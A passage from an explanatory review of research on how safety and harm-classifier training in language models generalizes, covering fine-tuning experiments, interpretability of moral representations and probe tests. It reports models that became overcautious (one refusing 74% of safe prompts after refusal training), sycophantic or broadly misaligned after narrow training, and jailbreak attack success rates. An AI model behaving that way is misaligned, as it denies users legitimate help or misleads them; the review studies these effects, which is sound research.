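Each model learned from 500 of these safety examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The broad models' safety examples covered many kinds of harm, while the narrow models' covered only harassment or only illegal acts. To make sure that one category was new to each narrow model, Del Pinal and colleagues used two AI systems to screen 700 candidate examples. The systems found two harassment prompts that touched on chemical or biological harm, which the researchers removed, and no illegal-acts prompts that involved misinformation.

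The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful after training.

| Constitution | Broad training, all harms | Harassment only, all harms | Harassment only, chemical/biological | Illegal acts only, all harms | Illegal acts only, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
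| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |
| None (source model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

Even the worst narrow model, the Subordinate one trained on harassment, gave about 56 percentage points fewer harmful answers than the source model. But the training carried over unevenly to other kinds of harm. On chemical and biological requests, harassment training left 32 to 44% of answers harmful, while training on illegal acts left 5 to 14%, about as low as broad training did. This may be because asking for help with a dangerous chemical is more like asking for help with a crime than like bullying a colleague.

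Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training examples. The source model agreed with about 60% of both the deontological and the utilitarian positions. After training on harassment alone, the deontological model agreed with 96% of the deontological positions and 35% of the utilitarian ones, while the consequentialist model agreed with 32% and 84%. Training on illegal acts produced smaller gaps. The other two constitutions are harder to assess, because the source model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics positions, and the broad Subordinate model hedged on many questions.

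This is good evidence that narrow training on replies can give a model a recognisable moral outlook, but much weaker evidence that training on labels can. All four models learned to refuse the same harmful prompts, so replacing every refusal with the label "harmful" would have made the safety parts of their training sets identical. The differences in outlook must therefore have come from the wording of the replies, including the reasons they gave, which a classifier's labels leave out. Of these results, labels might reproduce only the drop in harmful answers, which all four models shared.

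The experiment has other limits. It used one small model, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged both the harmfulness of the answers and the ethical positions. It compared the trained model with the source model, not with a copy given the same amount of neutral training. The screening covered only one category, so a harassment example might still have touched on another, such as cybercrime. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

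### Good behaviour in the wrong place

That last problem can be severe. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B only to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its unsafe answers on three general benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.14%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, which looks like strong emergent alignment on benchmarks of harmful requests. It also refused 74% of a set of safe prompts that merely looked dangerous, up from 2% before training.

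López-Ávila and colleagues added matched pairs of harmful and harmless political requests to the training data. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%. Hard negatives had the same effect in the earlier regression example.

Del Pinal and colleagues' models can't have learned to refuse everything, since they took clear positions on most of the ethics questions. They might still have started refusing innocent requests on sensitive subjects, and nobody can tell whether they did from a falling rate of harmful answers alone.

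Training a model on good behaviour can make it behave worse in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained several models on behaviour that was appropriate in one context and tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned responses about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29 and 51%. The models had learned the behaviour without learning when it was appropriate. A threat classifier could make a similar mistake by judging jokes between friends with a rule that works for anonymous messages.

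### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If spread follows a regular pattern, developers could estimate it without testing every subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then compared the share of unsafe answers in the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the share in other domains such as cooking or home repairs, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two shares roughly followed

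$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes about 1.28). The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and $\alpha$ sets the starting level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will then give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical figure rises to 90%, the home-repair figure rises to 61%. Halving the slope $\beta$ to 0.3 lowers that 61% to 45%, but leaves the 31% unchanged. A lower slope therefore reduces unsafe home-repair advice only when the model gives unsafe medical advice more than half the time.

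A single line closely fitted the pooled results from five models for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison ($R^2$ of at least 0.9). Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by reducing the learning. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, where early stopping couldn't separate learning from spread, but less well with their insecure-code runs, where it usually could.

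Updating only part of the model did change the slope. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained three of them at a time. For transfer from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. Across the whole experiment, last-layer training reduced unsafe transfer but didn't eliminate it, although in one pair of sample answers, a model trained this way is unsafe about medicine and safe about home repairs.

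Training only the last layers also did not stop sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users too readily, from spreading. Models trained to be sycophantic about law were about equally sycophantic about other subjects, whichever layers the training had changed. Nobody knows whether moral disapproval would spread more like unsafe advice or more like sycophancy. A developer who wants to keep a guard model narrow could reasonably try training only the last layers, but would have to check whether the model stayed narrow.

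Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a way to predict the spread before training. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training prompts in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a wholesale switch to an evil persona. That seems right, though training could still produce a persona that some subjects bring out more than others.

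The same measurement might work for a threat classifier. If confessions of fraud lie close to the training threats in the underlying model's activations, and friendly messages about money lie further away, developers would know before training that the classifier might also flag the confessions.

### Training that stays narrow

Anthropic has reported much less spread in some of its own training of Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases that closely resembled a test of fictional dilemmas. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits didn't. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better and cut the model's misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

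In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is a general statement from people who do this work, not an experimental result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any narrow lesson about harm will generalize broadly.

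There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the results on Mistral-7B. Del Pinal and colleagues began with a model that gave harmful answers to over 90% of harmful requests, so nearly any training towards refusal could improve it a lot, while a Claude model that already behaves well has far less room to improve. Their training replies were also full of reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues' more successful methods used advice and statements of principle, which also explain why an action is right or wrong. If explanations make the training generalize, training on labels should generalize less than training on advice or statements of principle.

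### Training on labels instead of answers

All of these experiments trained models to give users certain responses or to stop giving them, whereas a harm classifier learns to label text that someone else wrote. No experiment so far has trained a model only to label harm and then checked how it behaves on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still made it broadly misaligned. A training signal that contains little information can therefore have broad effects, at least when the model being trained is the one behaving badly. This weakens one reason to expect less from labels, which is that a yes/no label carries at most one bit, far less than a paragraph of bad medical advice. But a model that labels a death threat correctly isn't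 behaving badly, so any effect on its character should be mild.

Format seems to matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code while keeping its content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. For example, a question about the model's taste in music became a request for a function that returns its favourite kind, and the answer in both versions was out-of-tune recorder solos. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Labels look even less like conversation than code does, so carry-over from labelling to chat is probably even weaker. But this argument doesn't apply to learned broadening, because a confession of fraud reaches the classifier in the same format as a threat.

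*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) comes close to comparing labels with answers. In its experiments, models learned to respond to harmful instructions in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or with a safe reply written for that prompt. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning the unrelated sentence, and unlike learning the tailored replies. The fixed refusal is in effect a long label, because the model has to recognise harmful instructions to produce it but doesn't have to work out what is wrong with them.

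In one case, classifiers learned something narrower than intended. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the labelled data used to train guard models that judge a chatbot's answers. Among answers to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appeared almost only in those labelled "unharmful". Guard models from six families had learned, to varying degrees, to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. A guard model that relies on this surface cue could pass a harmful answer because it opens with an apology.

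*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) comes closest to testing carry-over. Researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and both models became easier to push into harmful answers. Training on labels can evidently affect what a model does elsewhere, but this doesn't look like moral learning, because training on maths problems and on code also weakened the models' safety. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), fine-tuning that included no harmful examples raised Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3%. Researchers testing whether a threat classifier becomes more judgmental in conversation would have to distinguish that change from this general drift.

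Training a model to recognise text can also reduce later misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 first learned to recognise its own writing and then received training known to cause misalignment. It ended up less misaligned on all four measures than a copy that had skipped the first step. Recognising one's own writing is closer to classification than giving advice is, though it doesn't involve judging harm.

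A few experiments have instead trained models on harmful answers and tested how they rate harm. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful answers and had the resulting models rate how harmful various answers were. The models overestimated the harm in harmless answers and underestimated it in harmful ones. The training may have distorted their judgment of harm, but Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

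Their other results suggest that a model's judgment can differ from its conduct. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice nearly always picked the description of a misaligned AI when asked which of two systems they resembled. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the well-behaved one, though they gave harmful answers too. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares the problem to an old question in moral psychology about how far people's moral judgments predict their actions. If judgment and conduct are partly separate in language models, researchers who study how training changes a model's answers may learn little about how it changes the model's scores, and vice versa.

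Costa and Vicente's results show why neutral controls matter for ratings in particular. They asked GPT-4o to play 100 different characters and fill in a questionnaire on moral values, using a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19% of its ratings were at either end of the scale. Training on insecure code raised that share to 73%, but training on secure code, the neutral control, also raised it to 48%. The insecure-code result alone could therefore overstate how morally extreme the model had become.

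### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same set of messages, half of them threats, and vary only the training outputs between copies.

| Copy | What it learns to produce for each message |
|---|---|
| Labels | "Threat" or "not a threat" |
| Labels with reasons | The same label and a sentence explaining it |
| Written replies | A reply that responds appropriately to the message |
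| Wrong labels | "Not a threat" for threats, and "threat" for harmless messages |
| Neutral labels | Whether the message mentions a place |

The copy with wrong labels is the closest equivalent of the insecure-code experiment, because it learns to make classification errors that could get someone hurt. The neutral copy controls for ordinary drift. All copies should get the same number of training steps, and the researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed emergent misalignment in only one of two runs. At least one model should be the size of a typical guard model, and at least one should have more than 200 billion parameters.

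Every copy would then answer yes or no to whether a message is a threat, for each message in matched guilty and innocent pairs like those described earlier. If a copy's scores differed more within each pair than the neutral copy's did, that would indicate learned broadening. To look for carry-over, the researchers would ask the copies for ordinary advice and have people rate how judgmental the answers are without knowing which copy wrote them. They would also use harmless requests containing alarming words to check whether a copy had just started refusing more, and a general knowledge test to check whether it had lost ability.

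If the copy trained only on labels gave higher scores to fraud and betrayal but its advice stayed the same, it would have learned a broader category without taking on a new character. If only the copies trained on reasons or written replies changed, the experiments on emergent alignment would be a poor guide to how classifiers behave. The persona hypothesis would gain the most support if the copy trained on wrong labels became malicious in conversation. Training another copy with a few dozen borderline jokes relabelled as threats would test the hypothesis's other prediction, which concerns careless labels.

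## What models' internal representations show about harm and wrongness

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but researchers have looked inside language models to see how they represent harm and wrongness. If the same parts of a model respond to threats, fraud and bad manners, training it to detect threats could more easily produce a classifier that also reacts to the other two than if the model processed threats separately.

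### How researchers read and change activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of a few thousand numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last word of a sentence can reflect who did what at the start. Neurons then process each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

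A direction is a pattern in which a model's activations can rise and fall together. To measure how strongly a message shows the pattern, researchers multiply each activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the results. With only two numbers per token, activations of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A linear probe consists of one direction and a cut-off. Training adjusts both so that, for example, harmful messages score above the cut-off and harmless ones score below it.

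An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along that direction. They can also add a direction, which they call steering. In activation patching, they run the model on two nearly identical phrases and copy the output of one attention head from one run into the other. If the model's verdict on mocking a child then moves towards its verdict on comforting one, that head carries part of the difference.

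### Moral judgment and other kinds of judgment

Psychologists disagree about whether people's moral judgment is separate from their other judgments. Elliot Turiel argued in 1983 that it is, because people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They see moral wrongs as more serious, and as wrong everywhere, even if an authority permits them. They would accept a school letting pupils call teachers by their first names, for example, but not letting pupils hit each other. Jonathan Haidt and others have instead treated moral judgment as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. If language models worked as Turiel described, a threat classifier might also flag fraud but not breaches of etiquette. If they worked as Haidt described, it might also flag someone answering emails during a wedding speech.

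In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used this debate to design a test for 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters each. The test used pairs of short phrases in which a small change makes the conduct better or worse by one particular standard.

| Standard | Example of a pair |
|---|---|
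| Morality | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard each was meant to illustrate, and 227 pairs passed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four standards, and 40 described a thing, such as a good or bad harvest, rather than anyone's conduct. On a scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs received an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other standards 0.2. The pairs about other standards therefore served as controls in which conduct is judged on nonmoral grounds.

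The models completed each phrase after "is morally" or just "is". Liga and colleagues added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". They had already used a separate set of phrases to pick ten attention heads in each model that affected its moral answers. If those heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the patching effects on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence.

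The share was no larger for moral pairs than for the other standards. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the moral share to the share for the other standards was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads' output also weakened every kind of judgment. With "morally" in the prompt, it reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other standards. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%.

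Liga and colleagues also tested the same ten heads on text they hadn't written, using 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. They conclude that the heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, which the models use for both moral and non-moral judgments.

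This result depended heavily on the choice of controls. Nearly every head had a bigger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, so a simpler test that compared only those two groups picked out 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model. A researcher using only that test could have concluded that most of the model was devoted to morality.

The circuit also responds to good or bad things that merely happen to a person. Liga and colleagues tested phrases about such events, including winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these phrases as on phrases about conduct. A threat classifier that relied on the circuit might therefore raise its score for someone's bad news as well as for their bad behaviour. Tests for broadening could usefully include a message such as "My sister lost her job on Friday", which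 is negative but need not involve any wrongdoing.

### Models can still tell the standards apart

The models use the same heads for every standard, but they can usually distinguish between the standards. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples, then had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". In 81 to 92% of cases, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen. Guessing would be right in 20% of cases.

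This knowledge only slightly influenced the verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed a direction associated with moral words from the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. In all but one, moral judgments weakened by 2 to 11%, and other judgments weakened less or stayed the same.

The distinction also held when the wording was closely matched. Some pairs differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the activations for the main pairs identified the moral case in 90% of these matched pairs. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants a narrow threat classifier, because the activations contain the information needed to train it to separate moral wrongs from mere imprudence.

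Features that seem to represent morality can simply be detecting a word. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated moral from neutral prompts, and most of these responded to the word "morally". When both phrases ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active for a phrase about a harvest as for a moral phrase. They were almost inactive for moral phrases without the word. Like the classifier that flags an accusation against a minister, one that used such features would react to the language of blame whether or not the writer had done anything wrong.

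Another difficulty in applying these results to guard models is that the evidence for a shared circuit, though good, is weakest for the kind of output that classifiers produce. The main tests measured the probabilities of words like "good" and "wrong", whereas a guard model answers "yes" or "no". When Liga and colleagues labelled the two versions of a phrase A and B and had the models choose one, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of ten in only six or seven of the 14 models, depending on the kind of pair. The tests also used short English phrases, and none of the models was run in its chat format.

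### How much different harms have in common

Research on harmful requests uses text closer to what a harm classifier handles, such as death threats, than the phrases about tents and hedges are. Shah and colleagues found the direction that their 55 harm probes share by stacking the probes' weights into a table and applying singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then the next best, and so on.

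The top direction also affected behaviour. Steering a Llama model away from it raised the share of safe answers on a set of harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of general ability. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%, but on a Qwen model the same attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

But the direction probably doesn't represent moral wrongness. One of the 55 "harms" is tax planning, which few people would condemn. The probes could have learned to recognise requests that a chatbot should handle carefully, or just the style of the dataset. On requests from other datasets, their combined accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probes by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader harm categories no better than chance.

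Findings differ on whether one direction holds all the information. After Shah and colleagues removed the original directions, the new probes they trained were still about 87% accurate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar test in which the signal was concentrated along the removed direction.

Better-matched prompts give a more useful picture. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote 100 pairs of requests for each of 11 categories, such as one for a hidden indoor cannabis farm and one for a hidden indoor tomato farm. The average difference between the harmful and harmless activations gave a direction $v_c$ for each category, and a mixed set of pairs gave a general harm direction $v_g$. They then subtracted from each category whatever it shared with general harm:

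$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is the general direction scaled to length 1. This is the same removal as in the two-number example. What remains is perpendicular to general harm, and Park and colleagues call it the category residual.

They added each residual to the activations for harmless requests and asked three models whether the requests could cause harm. The residual for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content made all three models much more likely to say yes. Those for fraud and malware had little effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Threats fall under hate, harassment and violence, so the models seem to represent something harmful about threats that the general direction leaves out. A threat classifier could in principle rely on that and stay narrow.

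Judgments of harm and refusals were again partly separate. In the Qwen model, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals in only 1% of cases.

Narrow signals can also become general ones as the model processes a message. When Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, the activations at later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, and moved further than when random perpendicular directions were added. A probe that reads one layer might escape this effect, but a guard model uses all its layers, and a specific signal about violence could feed into a general harm signal before the model answers. A developer therefore can't show that a guard model is narrow by finding that a specific signal is perpendicular to the general harm direction at a single layer.

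### Harm and the rest of morality

Some psychologists, including Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm. If that were true of language models, a classifier that learned to detect harm in general would be close to a general moral judge. Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped develop, instead divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

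In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five of these foundations in 14 models. Because of Turiel's distinction, they used breaches of social norms as the comparison. All seven models without chat training had a separate direction for each foundation, so the structure comes from training on human text. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence for several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. However, the separation from social norms was sometimes slight, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

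Separate directions for different moral foundations can still overlap. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six foundations on small OLMo models, using sentences with a moral element and matched neutral ones. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. If each direction combines a part common to all six with a part unrelated to the others, the common part accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this common part might be emotional intensity rather than morality. The 0.26 average also rests on only 32 training pairs per foundation.

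A quarter is far less than the 95% that Shah and colleagues reported for kinds of harm. One reason is probably that Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence, while Shah and colleagues did not match their prompts.

Liga and colleagues also used matched phrases but found considerable overlap. The directions that separated better from worse conduct on moral pairs and on pairs about other standards had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's results, which came from comparing sentences about loyalty or fairness with neutral ones and so mostly reflect differences in subject. Liga and colleagues instead compared good and bad versions of the same act, which isolates the moral or other evaluation. Models apparently represent different moral subjects largely separately but use much of the same mechanism to judge whether something is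 good or bad.

The training examples could therefore affect whether a threat classifier learns the subject or the verdict, since threats and neutral messages differ in both. Adding harmless messages about violence, such as news reports and film reviews, would make the subject less useful to the classifier and might push it towards the verdict. Adding confessions of fraud labelled "safe" would make the verdict less useful. A developer who added only the harmless messages about violence could reduce false alarms about violent films but still end up with a broader classifier.

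### Producing harm and recognising it

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that models use some of the same parameters to generate different types of harmful text. These parameters are largely separate from those they need to detect or explain harm.

Harm classifiers only detect harm, so the separation between detecting and producing it matters more for them than the mechanism shared by different kinds of harmful output. Even if a model uses the same parameters to produce threats and fraud, it may use different parameters to detect them. The separation is also another reason not to assume that the experiments on emergent misalignment, which mostly changed what models write, apply to models that only learn to label.

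### Probes on new models, prompts and languages

A probe that has learned a stable concept of harm should keep working when conditions change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this by training each probe on the activations of one of four base models, then applying it without retraining to two models derived from that base: a chat version and a reasoning model trained on a stronger system's written reasoning.

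The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt left out of their training, and measured the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The probes' AUCs were 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and switching to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027.

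This is surprising, because the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple model of two round clouds of prompts, a fixed probe keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them when that direction rotates by $\theta$. For the reasoning models, that predicts 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. Some of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

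The probes generalized much less well to new prompts than to new models. Tsatsos also tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and requests that sound harmful but aren't.

| Prompts | Share flagged by the four probes at their default threshold |
|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The thresholds did not carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Recalibrating it would catch more of them but would also flag more harmless requests.

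The probes often flagged innocent requests about alarming subjects but almost never flagged ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting the appearance of danger, and these false alarms don't look like moral judgment. The probes still detected more than vocabulary. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73, well below every probe. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Neither test included confessions of adultery or fraud, so the results don't show how the probes would score wrongdoing that doesn't sound dangerous.

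A probe that looks sound in one language can fail in another. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the Qwen model's probe had an AUC of at least 0.977 in every language. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts use similar words, its AUC was 0.993 in French but only 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. The average drop in AUC from ordinary instructions to XSTest was 0.017 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.276 for those with little. A second model showed the same pattern.

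Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Scores also tended to be lower in languages that the model splits into more tokens per word, but with only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of this splitting from that of the amount of training text.

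The high scores also call for caution, because the test prompts were translations of the prompts the probe had trained on. A high score in French may partly reflect that the model represents a sentence and its translation alike. Tsatsos's probes, which were tested on new types of XSTest prompt, did less well even in English. The failure in Amharic is harder to dismiss, because the probe could barely separate harmful from harmless requests there even though it had already seen the English originals. A classifier could therefore be reasonably narrow in English but react to little more than subject matter in another language.

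### Whether a classifier uses what its model knows

A probe can fail even when the model represents the relevant distinction. Schwarz's probes blocked most legitimate requests on dangerous topics. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23 to 33%. But new probes trained on the matched labels recovered the distinction in all three models, so the activations already contained it. The original training examples had led the first probes to learn something cruder.

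The same reasoning applies to the general evaluation circuit. If a model uses the same heads to judge cruelty and bad manners, a threat classifier could broaden, but the classifier may have learned to rely on the part of the activations specific to violence. None of these studies checked what a classifier trained only on threats relied on. Even a probe that transfers well may not have learned harm itself. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a probe for malicious requests that works better on new datasets, but calls the improvement a more transferable readout, "not a verified concept".

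Researchers could use existing methods to test whether a guard model trained on threats uses the evaluation circuit to judge fraud. If the model gave higher scores to the guilty messages in matched pairs about fraud, they could remove the ten evaluation heads and score the pairs again. As a control, they could instead remove ten random heads from the same layers. If the score gap within the pairs shrank only when they removed the evaluation heads, that would show that the model was using the circuit.

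They would also need to score real threats after the removal. If those scores stayed high while the gap for fraud disappeared, the developers could narrow the classifier by retraining it to depend less on those heads. If the scores for threats also fell sharply, the classifier would have been detecting threats largely by judging them to be bad, and removing its wider judgments would make it worse at detecting threats.

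## Tests of harm classifiers on new content and changed rules

Researchers can also study what rule a classifier applies by changing its inputs, without looking inside it. They can keep the policy fixed and change the content, for example by giving a classifier trained on threats from one website threats from another, or threats worded to escape detection. They can also keep the content fixed and change the policy, so that the same message breaks one set of rules and complies with another.

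Testing a classifier on new content measures how often it fails, but a single failure can have several causes. If a threat classifier flags a joke about murdering someone at chess, it may have relied on the word "murder", it may have been trained under a policy that covered jokes, or it may react to violent talk in general. Changing the policy helps to separate these causes. Suppose a guard model classifies the joke twice, first under a rule against any mention of killing and then under a rule against serious threats only. A model that ignores the rule will give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Over many rules, a model with a fixed idea of harm will be right only when the policy agrees with that idea.

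Changing the rules works as a test only for classifiers that take the policy as an input. A probe, or a classifier that learned its category from labels, has no written rules to change. An answer that stays the same under new rules doesn't prove that a model has a concept of harm, since the model might answer "safe" to everything.

### Injuries in fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to build a harm classifier that almost never missed an injury. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they trained it to read three sentences of a story and flag a proposed fourth if a character was injured in it. Even this category was hard to define. The labellers needed an eight-page guide, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* Injuries to vampires, elves and dragons counted,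 but injuries to zombies, skeletons and AIs did not.

On 100,033 new extracts from the same kind of fiction, the final classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries. But at the very strict threshold Ziegler and colleagues had set, it also flagged 24.5% of the harmless sentences, giving about 24,000 false alarms and a precision of 9%. The false alarms did little harm in this case, because a story generator can propose another sentence. We can't tell from the false-alarm rate alone whether those sentences described other wrongs.

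Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to find injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it on what they found. After that training, contractors using a tool that suggested word changes needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Most of the failures they still found were implied or borderline injuries, but the researchers could find blatant examples themselves. In one that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, a man's knees explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier gave the passage a 0.04% chance of containing an injury. The death came between a gentle romantic scene and a burst of text resembling search-engine spam, so the classifier seems to have given more weight to the passage's tone than to the event. In another, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button in time, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. Missing that injury suggests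 a poor grasp of cause and effect, which is unsurprising in a model with 304 million parameters.

### Who a post mentions

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) trained a hate speech classifier 100 times on random portions of 27,665 labelled posts from the social network Gab, testing it each time on the rest. They estimated how warm and competent each social group is stereotyped to be by measuring how close the group's name lies to words for those traits in a statistical model of English. The classifier made more false positives and more false negatives on posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as colder or less competent.

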